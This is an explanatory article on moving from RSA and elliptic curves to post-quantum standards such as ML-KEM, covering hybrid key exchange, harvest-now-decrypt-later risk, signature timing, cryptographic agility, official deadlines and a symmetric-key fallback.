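The NSA wants users to move to newer public-key systems. But Schneier believes newer systems are more vulnerable to AI because people have studied them less. If he is right, someone who replaces RSA with ML-KEM in December 2026 gives up an algorithm that has survived 49 years of attacks for one that AI may weaken sooner. Schneier guessed that the NSA gave this advice because elliptic curves must be broken, but moving makes sense even if he is wrong about that.

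One reason to move to post-quantum encryption is that a large quantum computer would break the older systems. CIRG still recommended the transition after reviewing Claude's quantum attack on lattices, because delay would prolong reliance on systems that a far smaller quantum computer than the attack requires could break.

The undisclosed findings are another reason to move to the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI say that these standards use different mathematics and "do not share the same weaknesses", though ML-KEM could have weaknesses of its own. The companies' actions are more persuasive. They know what they found, and they have brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They would be unlikely to hurry to depend on ML-KEM if they had found similar weaknesses in it.

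Users can also combine old and new algorithms. A reader called Soatok replied under Schneier's post that anyone worried about how new post-quantum algorithms are should use these hybrids, and would then be "safe against both known risks and novel ones".

### How a hybrid combines two secrets

Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the White House budget office's instructions to federal agencies, describes how a hybrid works in TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections. The browser first sends two public values, one for X25519 and one for ML-KEM-768. The server replies with its own X25519 value and uses the browser's ML-KEM key to wrap a random secret that only the browser can unwrap. The two machines now share two secrets, *s*₁ from the curve and *s*₂ from the lattice. They join these end to end and put the result through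 a key derivation function, a procedure whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the whole input:

*K* = KDF(*s*₁ ‖ *s*₂)

The keys for the symmetric cipher come from *K*. An attacker who breaks only X25519 learns *s*₁ but lacks the 256 bits of *s*₂, so they learn nothing useful about *K*. The same is true of an attacker who breaks only ML-KEM. If designers had taken half of *K* from each secret, breaking one scheme would have revealed half the key.

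A hybrid key exchange takes about 2,300 bytes per connection, compared with 64 for X25519 alone. Vought calls hybrids "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and tells agencies to weigh the trade-offs before using them. That seems too pessimistic for key exchange, given how much web traffic already uses a hybrid.

Soatok's promise goes a little too far, though, because a hybrid fails if both halves fail. If the undisclosed weakness affects Curve25519, as Valsorda suspects, the common hybrid may be little stronger than ML-KEM alone against anyone who has the attack, though it is no weaker. ML-KEM is the algorithm Schneier worries about. Engineers have also defined a hybrid of ML-KEM-1024 with P-384, a curve the NSA still accepts. But a large quantum computer would break any curve, so a hybrid that offers lasting protection if one half fails would need two post-quantum schemes built on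 different mathematics.

### Why key exchange comes first

An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic and wait for a way to read it. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that a company can upgrade both ends of a connection next year, but whoever recorded this year's traffic will still have their copy. A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca expresses the problem. Suppose that data must stay secret for *x* years, that changing the system takes *y* years, and that a practical attack is *z* years away. Some of the data is at risk if

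*x* + *y* > *z*

A clinic that must protect its records for 20 years and needs five years to change its systems is at risk if an attack arrives within the next 25 years.

The value of *x* varies enormously. On SMBlog, Bellovin writes that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, but that he doesn't really worry about someone reading his Amazon purchase history in 75 years. He warns readers that the NSA's threat model is probably not theirs.

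For most signatures, *x* is close to zero. A browser checks a website's signature when it connects, so a forgery made in 2035 can't impersonate a bank in 2026. The new signatures only have to be in place before the attack works. This is why Vought's timetable has agencies move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures in 2031.

The switch to new signatures is harder to finish than the switch to hybrid key exchange, which protects each connection as soon as both ends support it. Adding a new root key prepares devices for the change but does not protect them. As Hurst explains, an attacker who can forge certificates under the old root can fool every device that still trusts it, including those that already trust its replacement. The new signatures are also much bigger. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, which is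 38 times as much as a typical elliptic-curve signature and more than the 1–2 kilobytes Vought gives.

The government set its timetable in June, on the assumption that forgers would need a quantum computer. If AI has found an attack on common curves that runs on ordinary computers, 2031 may be too late. Valsorda wrote that post-quantum authentication had gone "from a later thing to a now thing", though he still puts key exchange first.

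### Making algorithms replaceable

Nobody can promise that ML-KEM will remain secure, so users also need to be able to change algorithms again. NIST (2025) calls this cryptographic agility and defines it as the capabilities an organisation needs to replace algorithms in its software, hardware and infrastructure "while preserving security and ongoing operations".

The first step is to find out which encryption algorithms are in use. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) describes six steps in the NSA's advisory, starting with this inventory. Large organisations often don't know which algorithms their systems contain, because suppliers chose them years ago. Vought recommends automated tools that search code and network traffic for these algorithms.

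The choice of algorithm should be in a configuration file, so that an administrator can change it without waiting for a new version of the program. The systems that create and store keys must handle new types of key as well as old ones. Protocols should let two machines identify which algorithms they both support, so that an upgraded machine can still talk to one that hasn't been upgraded.

That last feature can be dangerous because it allows downgrade attacks, in which someone tampers with the opening messages so that both machines settle for an old, weak algorithm. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could push many browsers and servers down to 512-bit keys, a leftover from the US export rules of the 1990s. Vought therefore wants administrators to be able to make devices refuse everything outside an approved list. To be usefully agile, a system must be able to remove algorithms as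 well as add them.

Hardware is the most difficult part. Many devices check that an update is genuine using a method fixed in the chip, and if that method fails, the owner can't safely install a replacement. Hurst suggests asking suppliers, before buying, how to change the algorithm a device uses to verify its software. If that requires replacing the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product.

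He illustrates how slowly governments change with DNSSEC, a system of signatures that protects internet addresses from tampering. The budget office told US agencies to adopt it by December 2009. Almost 17 years later, NIST still finds federal domains without it in its scans.

### Where the advisers differ

The NSA, NIST, CIRG and Valsorda all want users to move to the post-quantum standards. They differ on the details:

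| | Security level | Hybrids | RSA and P-384 | Further standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | the largest versions, for national security systems | acceptable if needed | 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 for root keys for now | expected no major changes to its list in March |
| NIST | approves several levels | permitted for key exchange | deprecated after 2030, banned after 2035, with faster dates to come | a non-lattice key-exchange standard is in preparation |
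| CIRG | the highest each application can support | encouraged, using different mathematics | no specific advice | wants more, even if less efficient |
| Valsorda | ML-KEM-768 for web connections | yes, immediately | a stopgap where ML-DSA isn't possible | not discussed |

The largest versions are ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, which Stern (2026) lists in a March presentation along with AES-256. Valsorda thinks the NSA chose them because it wants 256 bits of security throughout, not because it doubts the smaller ones. He recommends the hybrid with ML-KEM-768 because it is the most widely available. CIRG's advice is better where software supports the larger size, which adds fewer than 900 bytes to a connection. The larger version also has more blocks, and extra blocks make Claude's attack require much more computation. But a user who can get ML-KEM-768 today should not wait for ML-KEM-1024.

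The NSA and NIST differ on RSA mostly in timing. The NSA is describing what to use where ML-DSA isn't ready, while NIST is setting the date by which everyone should have stopped using RSA. NIST's October plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, according to Ivezic (2026) in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. Deprecated algorithms remain usable, but their users accept a known risk. Bellovin takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. Hurst is more cautious. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified 3,072-bit RSA and P-384, so he would expect the advisory to include them with or without a new attack. On either reading, both are only temporary options.

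CIRG's request for more standards is the most direct response to Schneier's objection, because it would give users an alternative if lattices fail. They already have the hash-based SLH-DSA for signatures, but there is no finished NIST alternative for key exchange, as Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out. NIST has chosen the code-based scheme HQC, and SecurityWeek's *NIST Announces HQC as Fifth Standardized Post Quantum Algorithm* gives 2027 as the expected date of the final standard. SecurityWeek rightly advises organisations not to wait for it. Even once it is finished, HQC may not be an ideal backup, because it keeps its keys small by repeating a pattern, much as structured lattices do, and code-based cryptography was one of the areas where Green expected AI to find plenty of weaknesses.

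### Deadlines and the cost of haste

These were the main dates as of early December 2026:

| Date | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | US national security systems | new purchases must be quantum-resistant |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | own systems migrated, critical ones earlier |
| 2029 | Google | own systems migrated |
| End of 2030 | US federal agencies | key exchange on priority systems |
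| 1 January 2031 | UK organisations with sensitive, critical or complex systems | most important migration work finished |
| 2031 | US federal agencies | signatures on priority systems |
| 2035 | US federal agencies and national security systems | everything else |

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order moved the federal deadline for completing the change from 2035 to 2030. But Vought's instructions for carrying out the order set 2030 as the target for removing as much of the risk as feasible, and give agencies until 2035 for their remaining systems. Some of these dates will probably move when NIST publishes its faster timetable.

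The two AI companies plan to finish at least three and a half years before the end-of-2030 deadline for federal agencies' priority systems. Few other organisations could do the same, because a young technology company that writes much of its own software can change it far more easily than a hospital or a power grid, where equipment may run for decades.

Moving too fast is also risky. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade and cites the recent outage at the US Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the havoc network changes can cause. NIST asked for "both urgency and care". The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but according to Otto he still recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

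Valsorda is as worried about elliptic curves as anyone, but he concedes that bugs letting an intruder run programs on someone else's machine might still matter more than cryptography. An organisation that delayed fixing those bugs to replace P-256 could easily end up less secure. New cryptographic code will have bugs too. A hybrid helps because a mistake in the ML-KEM software that leaks its secret would not necessarily expose the other algorithm's secret.

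A reasonable first step would be to turn on hybrid key exchange wherever existing software supports it, then list the systems whose cryptography can't be changed and stop buying more of them. Replacing signatures and old hardware needs testing and will take years. Most people don't manage any of this themselves, and Valsorda advises them to make sure they can update things.

### A world without public-key cryptography

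All this advice assumes that at least one kind of public-key system survives. In his 2018 essay about aliens, Schneier wrote that losing them all would be "a huge blow to security" but thought people could adapt, because symmetric ciphers would still work.

The difficulty would be getting keys to people. If every pair among a billion users needed its own key, they would need about 5 × 10^17 keys. Kerberos, a system from the 1980s that Schneier gives as a precedent, avoids this with a central server that shares one long-term key with each user and each service. When a user wants to reach a service, the server generates a temporary key and issues two copies, one encrypted for the user and one for the service. Schneier's other precedent, the GSM mobile-phone standard, shows that shared keys can work for very large numbers of people. In GSM, the network operator and the phone's SIM card share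 a key from the start.

Both designs depend on a central party that could read everything and whose failure would cut everyone off. Schneier suggests spreading trust, for example by having two people collect a piece of their key from each of five servers. If they need all five pieces, a spy must break into all five servers. If the spy has a 10 per cent chance of getting into each one (an invented figure), the spy succeeds once in 100,000 times. But if each server is offline 1 per cent of the time, nearly 5 per cent of the two people's attempts to connect will fail.

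Secret sharing, which Schneier also mentions, can split a key into five pieces so that any three are enough to reconstruct it. The users are then cut off only about once in 100,000 attempts, but the spy's chance of getting the key rises to just under 1 per cent. These calculations depend on the servers being independent, but a single bug in software they all use could expose all five.

Each user would still have to share a first key with every server. Schneier suggests registering in person, perhaps at the shop that sells the phone, and then using the phone to help create a key for a computer. This would work for banks and telephone companies, which already meet many of their customers. It would be much more awkward for a new website open to visitors from anywhere.

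Schneier expected the change to weaken forward secrecy, the property that stealing a long-term key doesn't expose old conversations. Today, two machines can agree on a fresh key for each session and then delete it. In a system like Kerberos, a thief who had recorded the traffic and later stole a user's long-term key could decrypt all the temporary keys sent encrypted with it. Users could limit the damage by regularly replacing the long-term key with a hash of itself and deleting the old one, but they would have to stay synchronized with the servers. Some digital signatures would still work. SLH-DSA needs only a secure hash function, so phones could still check that an update was genuine.

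US policy is moving away from such designs. Vought's memo tells agencies to avoid protocols based on symmetric keys, and Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post Quantum Cryptography* reports that the defence department wants symmetric keys phased out by the end of 2030. This presumably means keys handed out in advance, since the NSA requires AES-256, which is a symmetric cipher. The policy is sensible while public-key cryptography works, because shared keys are hard to deliver and replace. But it will leave the government with less of the equipment and experience that Schneier's fallback would need.
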